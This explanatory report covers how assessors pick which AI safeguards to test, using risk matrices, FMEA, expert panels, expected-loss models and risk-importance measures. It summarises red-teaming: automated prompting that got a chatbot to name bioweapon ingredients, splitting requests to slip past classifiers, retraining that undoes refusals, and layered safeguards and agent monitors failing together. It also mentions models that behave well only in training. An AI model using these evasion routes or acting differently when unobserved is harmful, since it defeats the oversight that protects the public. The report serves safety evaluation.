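# Choosing which AI safety measures to test and which to accept on expert judgement

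## What does it mean to test, accept or drop a safeguard?

A safeguard is any measure meant to make harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system less likely or less severe. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for weapon designs, a rule about which employees may copy a model, and a board committee with the power to stop a release. The companies that build AI systems choose and run most safeguards. Government institutes, regulators and auditors must judge whether a system is safe enough with its safeguards in place, but there are far more safeguards than they can study. So for each one, somebody decides, openly or by default, whether to test it by measuring its effect, accept it on expert judgement because it is established practice, or drop it as unlikely to work.

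Many writers use "mitigation" or "control" to mean much the same as "safeguard". *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) defines a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". Read strictly, this definition excludes every measure that fails, so nobody could apply it without already knowing which measures succeed. Defining a safeguard by its purpose avoids this problem, because a measure can then be a safeguard even if it turns out to be worthless.

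### Kinds of safeguard

Some safeguards change the model itself. In refusal training, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and train the model further on these pairs until it imitates them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop advanced AI models, describes this and other practices among them in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). It also notes that anyone able to retrain the model can undo the refusals, sometimes with only a few dozen harmful examples.

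Input and output filters check the text going into and out of a model without changing the model itself. The usual filter is a classifier, a second model that estimates how likely text is to break the rules and blocks it if the estimate passes a threshold. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples it generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

Access limits determine who may use which version of a system. For example, a developer might verify a medical researcher's identity before offering them a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. With monitoring, the developer keeps logs of use over time and later searches them for patterns that a filter missed when it checked each message separately.

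Security controls guard against theft. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's filters or account checks. *The AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's online catalogue of safeguards, lists multi-factor authentication as a security control, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Reporting includes safeguards such as a shared record of near-misses that other companies can learn from. Governance determines who makes decisions inside the company, and a typical example is a board committee that can veto a deployment.

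The Frontier Model Forum leaves organisational security and risk governance out of its report, while Saeri and colleagues include both. Saeri and colleagues also count audits and red teaming (simulated attacks by people trying to make a system misbehave) as mitigations. That is defensible, but red teaming prevents harm only when somebody acts on the findings, by repairing a filter or holding back a release. Its more direct use is to test the other safeguards.

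### The decisions and the questions behind them

Testing a safeguard means measuring its efficacy, or how much it reduces the harm it targets. The result determines the safeguard's credit, which is the amount of risk reduction that assessors attribute to it. Assessors then estimate the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, by subtracting the total credit from the risk of the unprotected system.

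Accepting a safeguard means giving it credit without measuring its efficacy in the case at hand. For example, an institute that accepts multi-factor authentication relies on what specialists already believe about it, rather than testing it with stolen passwords at each company it visits. The institute does only an implementation check, which confirms that the safeguard is present, switched on and correctly configured but does not measure its efficacy.

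Dropping a safeguard means judging it unlikely to work, spending no effort on testing it, and giving it no weight when deciding whether the system is safe enough. The provider can still leave it in place if it takes almost no money or effort to keep.

A company that gives a safeguard too much credit underestimates the residual risk and may release a system that it should have held back. Too little credit leads the company to add unnecessary protection or to withhold a system that would have benefited people.

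When a company reports that it has "verified" a safeguard, it may mean that the safeguard is present, that it works as designed, or that it reduces harm. An engineer can confirm that a classifier for requests about biological weapons is present by inspecting the configuration. The classifier should run on every route into the model, including the interface that other companies' software uses, and its threshold should be the intended one. To find out whether it works as designed, the engineer needs a set of requests with known labels. If the classifier flags 95 of 100 dangerous requests and lets ordinary chemistry homework through, it works as designed, at least on those requests.

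Whether the classifier reduces harm depends on real attackers, who are not in the test set. The Frontier Model Forum notes that users can get round classifiers built on prompted language models by splitting a malicious request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. A determined attacker may do that. Another may switch to a competitor's model, and a third would have failed in the laboratory even with the chatbot's help. The classifier prevents little or no harm in these three cases, but its score of 95 doesn't reflect them.

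A safeguard usually has to be present and working before it can reduce harm. But a logging system that nobody can search may still deter an employee who believes that someone reads the logs. Technical tests can't easily detect this kind of deterrence, which is one reason to ask separately whether a safeguard works and whether it reduces harm.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers carry out "mitigation effectiveness assessments" to verify that their measures reduce risk as intended. The methods it lists, such as internal safety teams, external red teams and rewards for outsiders who report flaws, mostly show how a safeguard behaves under attack. Estimating how much the safeguard reduces harm also requires assumptions about who attacks, how often, and what they do after a failure.

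### Why not everything can be tested

The number of proposed safeguards alone makes it unlikely that all of them will be tested. Saeri and colleagues extracted 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks that governments, standards bodies and research groups published between 2023 and 2025. They did this by hand after finding that language models invented, merged or omitted entries. Of the 831, 203 came from a profile on generative AI by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 170 from a UK government paper and ten from a Californian bill. The team sorted 815 of the mitigations into 23 subcategories and could not place the other 16.

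The figure of 831 overstates the number of distinct measures, because different documents recommend similar things in different words. Four of the 13 documents, which supply 71 of the entries, do not indicate which risk each measure addresses. Efficacy is a reduction in some particular harm, so anyone testing one of those 71 measures first has to decide which harm to measure. About 30% of the entries (248) concern governance and oversight, and many of these are hard to test by experiment. For example, nobody can compare the accidents a company has over a decade with whistleblower protection to those it would have had over the same decade without it.

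A neighbouring field offers clearer evidence of how much testing happens in practice. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem et al., 2026) reviewed writing on a style of programming in which a person describes software in ordinary language and an AI model writes the code. The review found 272 safeguard items in 151 sources, excluding sources that gave only general background. Each item is one source's treatment of one type of safeguard. The sources only recommended the safeguard in 149 items, described it in use in 85, and evaluated it empirically in 38 (14%).

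Those 38 evaluations provide limited evidence. Thirty came from outside the peer-reviewed literature, many from reports on tools or systems. Sixteen found a benefit, eight had mixed results, four found that the safeguard failed or left the problem in place, and ten gave no separate result for the safeguard. Several of the favourable findings were for a whole tool that included the safeguard, so they don't show what the safeguard contributed. Twenty-two evaluations covered automated validation, 15 covered human review, and one covered sandboxing, which means running the code in a closed environment. Nobody had evaluated systems for tracking where code came from, or guidance on when to avoid the practice. In one of the four failures, the functional tests worked as designed, but the generated program that passed them still contained security flaws.

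The 14% is a share of mentions in one area of software engineering, not the share of all AI safeguards that have been tested. It does show that recommendations in that area outnumber evaluations by about four to one, even though code takes fewer resources to test than most of what the 13 frameworks propose.

The public bodies that might close the gap are small. The UK's AI Security Institute attacks leading AI models to find their weaknesses. A New York Times report, which The Indian Express carried in 2026, put its staff at roughly 100 and described four specialists working on a single chatbot. The chatbot refused when they asked for the ingredients of a biological weapon. They then ran a program that sent thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The institute's red team also needed about six hours to extract hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT of the time. In that time, the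 team found one way through one product's safeguards, for one kind of misuse. To estimate what share of real attackers those safeguards stop, the team would have needed many more attempts and some idea of who the attackers are.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent ministry, plans to maintain current operations without growth, allotting £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). Divided evenly over 831 safeguards, £60 million comes to about £72,000 each. That would pay one researcher for about half a year at £145,000, the top salary below senior leadership in the New York Times report, and leave nothing for computing or the institute's other work. If the institute tested ten AI systems instead of one, it would have only about £7,200 per safeguard for each system. This estimate is crude, since some checks take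 an hour and many of the 831 safeguards overlap, but no plausible correction makes it possible to measure them all.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (2026), puts the American counterpart's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. The American body, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science and technology official, told Congress that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a commentary in the AI news publication Transformer, says the centre has the right expertise but too little authority, influence and money. More money would not solve all of the British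 institute's problems either, because it has no regulatory power and its researchers do not learn how companies train their top models.

Developers can look inside their own systems, but the number of safeguard combinations to test grows quickly. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards both individually and in combination, because parts that work correctly alone can fail together. A system with *n* safeguards has 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations of one or more. Three safeguards give seven combinations, which is manageable, but ten give 1,023. A developer who wanted complete results would have to test every combination against every kind of attack.

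### An invented example

An example with invented numbers illustrates these decisions. A government institute reviews a public chatbot that faces 1,000 serious misuse attempts a year. The chatbot has three safeguards. Refusal training stops 60% of the attempts, a classifier stops 90% of those that get past the refusals, and account screening, which looks at who is asking, stops 30% of what remains.

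| Safeguard | Attempts that reach it | Share it stops | Attempts it stops | Attempts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 400 |
| Classifier | 400 | 90% | 360 | 40 |
| Account screening | 40 | 30% | 12 | 28 |

With the safeguards in place, the number of successful misuses a year is 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 28. Each counts as one unit of loss, so the residual risk from misuse is 28 units a year, compared with 1,000 without safeguards.

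Each percentage applies only to the attempts that reach that safeguard. The classifier's 90% is for the 400 attempts that refusal training let through, which probably come from the more skilful users. A test on a random sample of harmful requests could give a quite different figure, which the institute could not simply put in the table.

The provider has two more safeguards. To guard against insider theft, it logs which employees open the files that hold the model's weights. Theft is a different harm from misuse by customers, so the logs account for none of the 972 failed attempts, and the example includes no estimate of how much theft they prevent. The provider also includes a warning in the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, telling it not to assist with dangerous requests. In the calculation, this warning accounts for none of the reduction.

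An implementation check could confirm fairly quickly that all five safeguards are present. It could not establish the 60%, 90% or 30% figures, or show whether the logs deter anyone or the warning text changes any answers. If the institute cannot test all five safeguards, its choice of which to test will depend on how it ranks misuse against theft and on whether a test result could change what it does next.

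## How are AI risks ranked, and how far can the rankings be trusted?

The institute in the invented example has to compare chatbot misuse, which succeeds 28 times a year, with theft of the model's weights, which may never happen. Safety engineers and public health officials routinely make such comparisons. Most of their methods rank harms by combining estimates of how bad each would be and how likely it is, so that they can direct money and attention to the harms ranked highest.

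### The risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with severity on one axis and likelihood or frequency on the other. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe how assessors build and use one. They first define the levels on each axis. In the UK National Health Service's version, the lowest severity is an injury that needs little or no treatment and no time off work, and the highest includes death. Before looking at any particular risk, the assessors give every cell a rating such as low, medium or high. They then estimate each risk's severity and frequency and read the rating from the matching cell.

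Rating risks on a matrix takes little time or training, and the World Health Organization recommends matrices for disease outbreaks and for drinking water. But the international standard on risk assessment techniques warns that different raters often disagree, and that the ratings can't be added up. No number of low risks equals one medium risk. This is a serious gap for the institute, because misuse is frequent and fairly mild in each case, theft is rare and severe, and many matrices would rate both as medium.

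In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed these grids mathematically and showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that a single category can cover very different quantities. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats his example of two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and another that spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably belong in the top frequency category, so the weekly leak is rated higher because each spill is more severe. Yet the hourly leak spills 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much fuel.

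Cox's best-known objection concerns hazards whose severity and frequency are negatively correlated, meaning that the worse ones are rarer. Suppose both quantities run from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as high, and that risk is severity multiplied by frequency. A hazard is rated high if both quantities are high, low if both are low, and medium if only one is high. Suppose also that every hazard's severity and frequency add up to 0.75.

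| Severity | Frequency | Matrix rating | Severity × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |

Every medium hazard in this set has a risk below 0.125, and every low one has a risk of at least 0.125. An assessor who used the matrix to choose between a medium hazard and a low one would be wrong every time, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time, which is why Cox uses the phrase "worse than useless". Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through his proof, adds that ranking errors can also occur when severity and frequency are unrelated, though less often.

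A negative correlation doesn't always have this effect. If severity and frequency add up to 1.2 instead of 0.75, no hazard gets a low rating, and every high-rated hazard carries more risk than every medium one. The effect depends on where the hazards lie on the grid as well as how they slope. Cox, as quoted by Wolters Kluwer, allowed that matrices "can indeed be very useful" when probability and consequence rise together, but he thought the opposite pattern may be common in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues agree, reasoning that people work hardest to prevent the worst harms and so make them rare. AI risks probably follow the same pattern, with many small harms such as wrong answers and few or no disasters so far.

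Vatanpour and colleagues tested this on real data by building a matrix for 12 infections that a blood transfusion can pass on. They used Canadian frequency estimates from 1987 to 1996, which ranged from less than one in a million to nine in ten. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. Even so, the matrix put the infections in the right broad order. Every infection rated medium had a larger calculated risk than those rated low, although the low category alone covered a thousandfold range. The reversal appeared only after the researchers added four artificial points taken from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium despite having a smaller risk than a virus rated low.

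This is mild evidence in favour of matrices, because only two of the 12 real infections were in the medium category, which left little opportunity for a reversal, and the severity values were judgements. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that organisations should keep the matrix to get staff talking about what could go wrong and how well prepared they are, but should not base decisions on its colours. They also describe a partial fix from the Canadian province of Alberta, where assessors assign a number to each level of frequency and severity and use the product to choose the cell. This probably prevents the worst reversals as long as the numbers are reasonable.

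### The risk priority number

Engineers who need a finer ranking often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a procedure that dates from 1949 and spread from the US military to car makers and hospitals. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) describes the steps. A team from several departments breaks a product or process into parts and lists the ways each part could fail, with their causes and effects. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and difficulty of detection (10 means existing checks will almost certainly miss it). Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. The team then works down the list from the highest number until time or money runs out.

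This method can rank a chatbot's risks badly. For example, a developer might score the risk that the chatbot gives someone usable instructions for making a pathogen at 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for difficulty of detection, which gives a priority number of 9 × 2 × 3 = 54. The risk that the chatbot invents a refund policy might score 3 × 6 × 4 = 72, so a developer who follows the ranking will address that risk first.

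The first problem is that the scores are ordinal, which means they put things in order without measuring how far apart they are. Multiplying them treats a severity of 9 as three times as bad as a severity of 3, even though a pathogen release could be millions of times worse than a wrongly promised refund. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005) criticises this use of ranks as quantities, along with the method's uneven sensitivity to small changes. In the chatbot example, raising the pathogen's detection score from 3 to 4 lifts its total from 54 to 72, level with the refund policy. If severity and occurrence were both 10, the same one-point change would add 100 rather than 18.

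The scale also has gaps, such as the one between the highest value, 1,000, and the next, 900. An article in Quality Digest points out that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different values, so many very different failures share a number. Barsalou gives the example of a threat to life that existing checks would very probably catch (10 × 6 × 2) and a barely noticeable fault that they would miss (2 × 6 × 10), which both score 120.

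In 2019 the American and German car industry associations introduced an alternative called Action Priority. Instead of multiplying the three scores, the team looks them up in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The table rates the threat to life as high priority and the barely noticeable fault as low. The team must respond to a high rating by improving something or writing down why the current precautions are enough. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores and found that acting on all high and medium ratings required about as many improvements as acting on every priority number of 100 or more, while acting only on high ratings required fewer. The simulation measured workload, so it can't show which method prevents more accidents.

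Neither version handles combinations of failures well. An FMEA normally considers one failure at a time, and Barsalou notes that it misses failures that need several events to happen together. Serious misuse of a chatbot often requires the refusals, the classifier and the account screening to all fail on the same attempt.

### Ranking by panel

Assessors can also ask people to rank harms directly. In a deliberative ranking, every panel member receives the same description of each risk and ranks the risks alone. The members then compare their reasons and rank again, and the organisers record both the final order and any remaining disagreement. This lets a panel weigh things that a two-axis grid leaves out, such as who suffers the harm and whether it is reversible. The Delphi method is similar, but members respond anonymously and in writing over several rounds, so senior or talkative members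 have less influence.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, is the largest exercise of this kind for AI. The team recruited 272 people from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. More than two-thirds of those who named their employer worked at universities or other research organisations, while nine people worked at leading AI companies and 12 in government. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America. Of the 826 experts invited directly or through colleagues' nominations, 163 completed the survey. Others volunteered or came through professional networks.

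The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, panel members saw the spread of earlier answers and other members' anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 members, 214 completed all three rounds. The questions covered 24 risk domains, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Members rated only the domains in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

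For each risk, members distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their present practices and add no further AI-specific measures. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The panel also judged which groups and industries are most vulnerable and who is responsible for addressing each risk. All members also chose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most.

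These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Panel members with expertise | Mean severity (1–5) | Mean chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
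| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or computer hacking, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or a system acting against its designers' aims. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people's deliberate use of AI to cause harm. A chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to either category. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead.

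The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. The panel considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable groups, and developers of general-purpose AI and governing bodies the most responsible for acting. It rated information, finance and national security as the most exposed industries.

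### How far to trust the 10%

The percentages are averages of opinion, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues, and each expert rated the subjects they work on. The 95% intervals indicate how much the average would vary with a different draw of similar experts, so they don't correct for any bias the whole pool shares. The averages also hide disagreement, which was greatest over the probability of catastrophe.

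Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. But one tournament that Saeri and colleagues cite used a threshold of 800 million deaths rather than one million, so the two sets of figures don't measure the same thing. The team describes its averages as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a wide margin, since a true figure of 1% would be within an order of magnitude of 10%.

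The definition of catastrophe makes high probabilities easier to reach. A risk qualifies if it causes catastrophic harm in any of ten areas, and some areas have lower thresholds than others. The scale places permanent authoritarian rule level with one million deaths, though the study concedes that it might belong with more than 100 million. A member who thought mainly about money could reasonably give a high probability to a $100 billion loss and a very low one to a million deaths, but the result records only that member's combined answer.

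If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel for this combined probability, and they caution against inferring a high one because the catastrophes are probably correlated. If the catastrophes overlapped completely, the chance of at least one could be as low as that of the most likely single risk. Someone who finds 85% implausible must think either that the risks overlap heavily or that the panel's figures for individual risks are too high.

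### When most risks pass the bar

Excluding risks with less than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe over five years removes only six of the 24, which still leaves too many for an institute that can study three. Saeri and colleagues point out that many safety frameworks in other fields would consider a 10% chance intolerable. MIT's public summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore calls for substantial mitigations, enforced rules and international coordination. More effort overall may be warranted, but these recommendations don't help the institute choose which risks to study first.

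Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. At 20%, two of the five risks in the table would remain (dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks). But the intervals for four of the five include 20%, so another panel's estimates could easily have left a different set. The severity scores are even closer together, with 0.05 points between first and fifth place on a five-point scale.

The ranking also depends on the question asked. Environmental harm and inequality rank outside the top five for severity under business as usual, yet they are among the five risks still above 10% with pragmatic mitigations. When all the members picked their main concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth on that list but 20th for severity. Some of the difference may come from who answered, because members could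 name concerns outside their own fields.

The study therefore supports rough groups better than exact positions. An institute could use it to justify looking at weapons and cyberattacks before overreliance, but not to justify putting dangerous capabilities ahead of competitive dynamics, because those two have the same severity score to two decimal places. The institute would also have to decide whether it cares most about average severity or about the chance of the worst outcome, because competitive dynamics are level with the other top-ranked risks on the first measure and several points lower on the second.

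### Models of expected loss

A quantitative model replaces the single judgement about a harm with a chain of smaller ones. The assessor writes down the events that have to happen before the harm occurs and estimates the probability of each, given that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these probabilities by the loss at the end gives the expected loss, the average over many imagined years:

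expected loss = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × P(harmful use, given success) × loss

The institute can use this to compare theft with misuse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year there is a 5% chance that an employee tries to steal the weights, a 20% chance that such an attempt succeeds, and a 25% chance that a stolen copy is used for serious harm. Suppose the harm would be 20,000 units, because the thief's customers can use the model without filters for years. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 20,000 = 50 units a year. This is more than the 28 units for misuse, so theft ranks higher, even though the full chain of events would happen only once in 400 years on average.

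The result is much less certain than it looks. The expected loss falls to 6.25 units if all three probabilities are half as large as estimated, and rises to 400 if they are all twice as large. Assessors usually estimate this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each probability from its plausible range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Then 90% of the results lie between about 15 and 166 units, and theft ranks above misuse in roughly four out of five repetitions. If the same optimistic view of the staff had distorted all three estimates, the errors would not be independent and the range would be wider.

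An answer of "probably theft, about four times in five" is more useful than two medium ratings in a matrix because it shows how certain the ranking is. The model also lets two assessors who rank theft differently check whether they disagree about how often employees attempt it or about how much damage a stolen copy would do. They couldn't tell this from a panel member's single figure for the whole risk.

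But the model includes only the routes that somebody thought of. If an outside hacker could also take the weights, the figure of 50 units is too low, and running more simulations will not reveal the omission. The quality of the inputs also varies widely between risks. Saeri and colleagues note that past cases of cybercrime can partly anchor an estimate, but that there are no historical rates for systems that act against human aims. For risks from such systems, the assessor must ask experts to estimate every link in the chain, which then presents their opinions in a more orderly form.

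### From harms to safeguards

All these methods rank harms, but the institute has to decide which safeguards to test. A harm may rank low because a safeguard is working, and the ranking alone doesn't identify that safeguard. In the blood data, for example, HIV has the highest severity in the matrix of Vatanpour and colleagues, but its rating is low because only about one donation in a million carried it. They attribute the matrix's lack of high ratings mainly to the effort that blood services had already put into controlling the most serious infections. A manager who read HIV's low rating as a reason to neglect donor screening could bring the risk back.

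A high rank is no better a guide, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations work or how tractable each risk is. The closest they came was to compare two scenarios. With pragmatic mitigations, members' estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics and from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. However, the description of these mitigations was deliberately brief, so members may have had quite different measures in mind. Their answers reflect confidence in an unspecified package and can't be used to estimate the effect of a particular measure, such as a classifier or an access rule.

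The same gap remains in the invented example after the institute has ranked theft first. Besides keeping access logs, the provider might require two employees to approve any copying of the weights and might limit how fast data can leave its network. All three measures are meant to lower the chance that an attempted theft succeeds, which appears in the model as a single figure of 20%. One of them might provide nearly all the protection, or any one might be enough by itself. To choose which to test, the institute has to estimate, for each measure, how far the expected loss would rise from 50 units if that measure failed.

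## How much does safety depend on each safeguard?

To find out how far a risk would rise if one safeguard failed, nuclear engineers take the safeguard out of their risk model and calculate again. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined the result as a ratio:

risk achievement worth = risk with the safeguard absent ÷ present risk

A value of 1 means losing the safeguard would not change the risk, and a value of 10 means the risk would be ten times as large. Vesely and colleagues, working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recommended the measure for deciding which parts of a plant most need upkeep and reliability checks. They also defined risk reduction worth, the present risk divided by the risk that would remain if the safeguard never failed. It helps engineers choose what to improve.

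Another common measure, Fussell-Vesely importance, is the share of the present risk that comes from accidents in which the safeguard fails. Engineers often calculate it like this:

Fussell-Vesely importance = (present risk − risk if the safeguard never failed) ÷ present risk

Rausand warns in *System Reliability Theory* that the literature doesn't always define these measures the same way, so anyone comparing two published values should check the formulas first.

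### The measures in the invented example

In the example, 28 of 1,000 misuse attempts succeed each year. Removing one safeguard at a time gives these results:

| Safeguard removed | Calculation | Successful misuses | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.7 | 28 | – |
| Classifier | 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 280 | 10 |
| Refusal training | 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.7 | 70 | 2.5 |
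| Account screening | 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.1 | 40 | 1.4 |

Refusal training stops 600 attempts, more than the other two safeguards combined, but safety depends more on one of the others. Without refusal training, the classifier and the account screening would catch 558 of those 600, assuming each stops the same share of attempts as before. The number of attempts a safeguard blocks is therefore a poor guide to how much safety depends on it.

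Declines short of total failure matter too. If the classifier's rate fell from 90% to 80%, the number of successful misuses would double to 56. The same ten-point drop would raise the number to 35 for refusal training and 32 for account screening.

Fussell-Vesely importance can't rank these three safeguards because every successful misuse has got past all of them, so each scores 1. The measure is more useful when harm can happen by several routes and each safeguard blocks only some of them.

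*Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta, 2018) shows that a safeguard's risk achievement worth can't exceed 1 divided by its probability of failure. The classifier misses 10% of attempts, so its maximum is 10. Refusal training misses 40%, which gives 2.5, and account screening misses 70%, which gives 1.4. All three reach their maximums because misuse has to get past every one of them. An unreliable safeguard can't score highly, because the present risk already includes most of its failures. A high score means that a safeguard works well and that little else would stop misuse if it failed.

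This affects how a provider should reduce risk. Suppose it wants to halve the 28 misuses a year. It could improve the classifier until it misses 5%, or add a fourth safeguard that stops half of the remaining misuses. Either change leaves 14 a year. But if the classifier then failed completely, there would be 280 misuses a year after the first change and 140 after the second. Vrbanić and colleagues describe the result of the first change as over-reliance on one highly reliable part.

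### When safeguards fail together

An institute that tests each safeguard separately can multiply the results only if the failures are independent, meaning that an attempt that gets past one safeguard is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Suppose the classifier stopped 90% of a standard set of harmful requests in testing, but stops only 50% of the attempts by the more skilful users who get past the refusals. Then 200 of the 400 attempts get past the classifier, and account screening reduces these to 140 misuses, five times the estimate.

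The classifier's risk achievement worth falls from 10 to 2 (280 ÷ 140). If the classifier still stops 90% of the 600 attempts that refusal training would have caught, removing refusal training raises the total only from 140 to 182, a factor of 1.3. Refusal training now ranks below account screening, which stays at 1.4.

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that harm requires more than one to fail. It is standard in nuclear safety, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both appeal to it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

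Real systems usually fall somewhere between these extremes. When several safeguards fail at once for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. They often describe it with the beta factor, the probability that, once one safeguard has failed, a common cause has made the others fail too. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, with a beta factor of 20%. They fail together from a common cause in 2% of cases and by coincidence in about 0.6% (0.08 × 0.08), for a total of 2.6%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness lowers the total only to about 2.05%, because the common cause makes it fail too.

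Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two checks on AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as deleting files, miss the same action. The test used 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two AI judges from the same company each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Pairing a judge with fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

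The experiment does not show that fixed rules always make a good second layer. Nobody in it was adapting their actions to get past the checks, and the rules missed 53% of one unfamiliar group of cases. Yang also found that a judge's and a rule set's scores alone did not predict what each would add. For example, an extra pack of rules cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. Yang could not establish why the judges failed together. They may share a blind spot, or some actions may be hard for any judge.

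Separate tests can mislead in another way when the attacker adapts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around an open model from 2023 with weak safety training, then used automated searches to try to get 100 kinds of harmful answer from it. They then removed the strongest safeguard, a classifier, and compared separate and combined tests of the other six. The separate attacks suggested that 47% of the harmful requests would defeat all six, but 57% got through when the researchers attacked the six together.

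The assembled system also refused more harmless requests than its safeguards did separately. Tested one at a time, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them. Together they refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone. Some safeguards change the prompt or the way the model answers, so later ones receive different inputs than they did in their own tests.

In this experiment, removing the classifier raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from about 2% to 57%, a measured risk achievement worth of about 25. The classifier alone let through 3%, so the experiment couldn't show that the other six safeguards added anything to it. A provider relying on all seven would have had roughly one layer of protection. These numbers don't carry over to current products, because the model is old and one safeguard provided most of the protection.

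Training methods may also fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai compared seven methods for making models behave safely with seven conditions under which such methods might fail. Three methods that suit today's way of building models, including training on human ratings of answers, shared five of the seven conditions. One is that the model learns to act well in training and badly elsewhere. The comparison rests on argument rather than experiment, and they call it exploratory. It suggests that a developer who combines these three methods should not multiply their failure rates to estimate the chance that all three fail.

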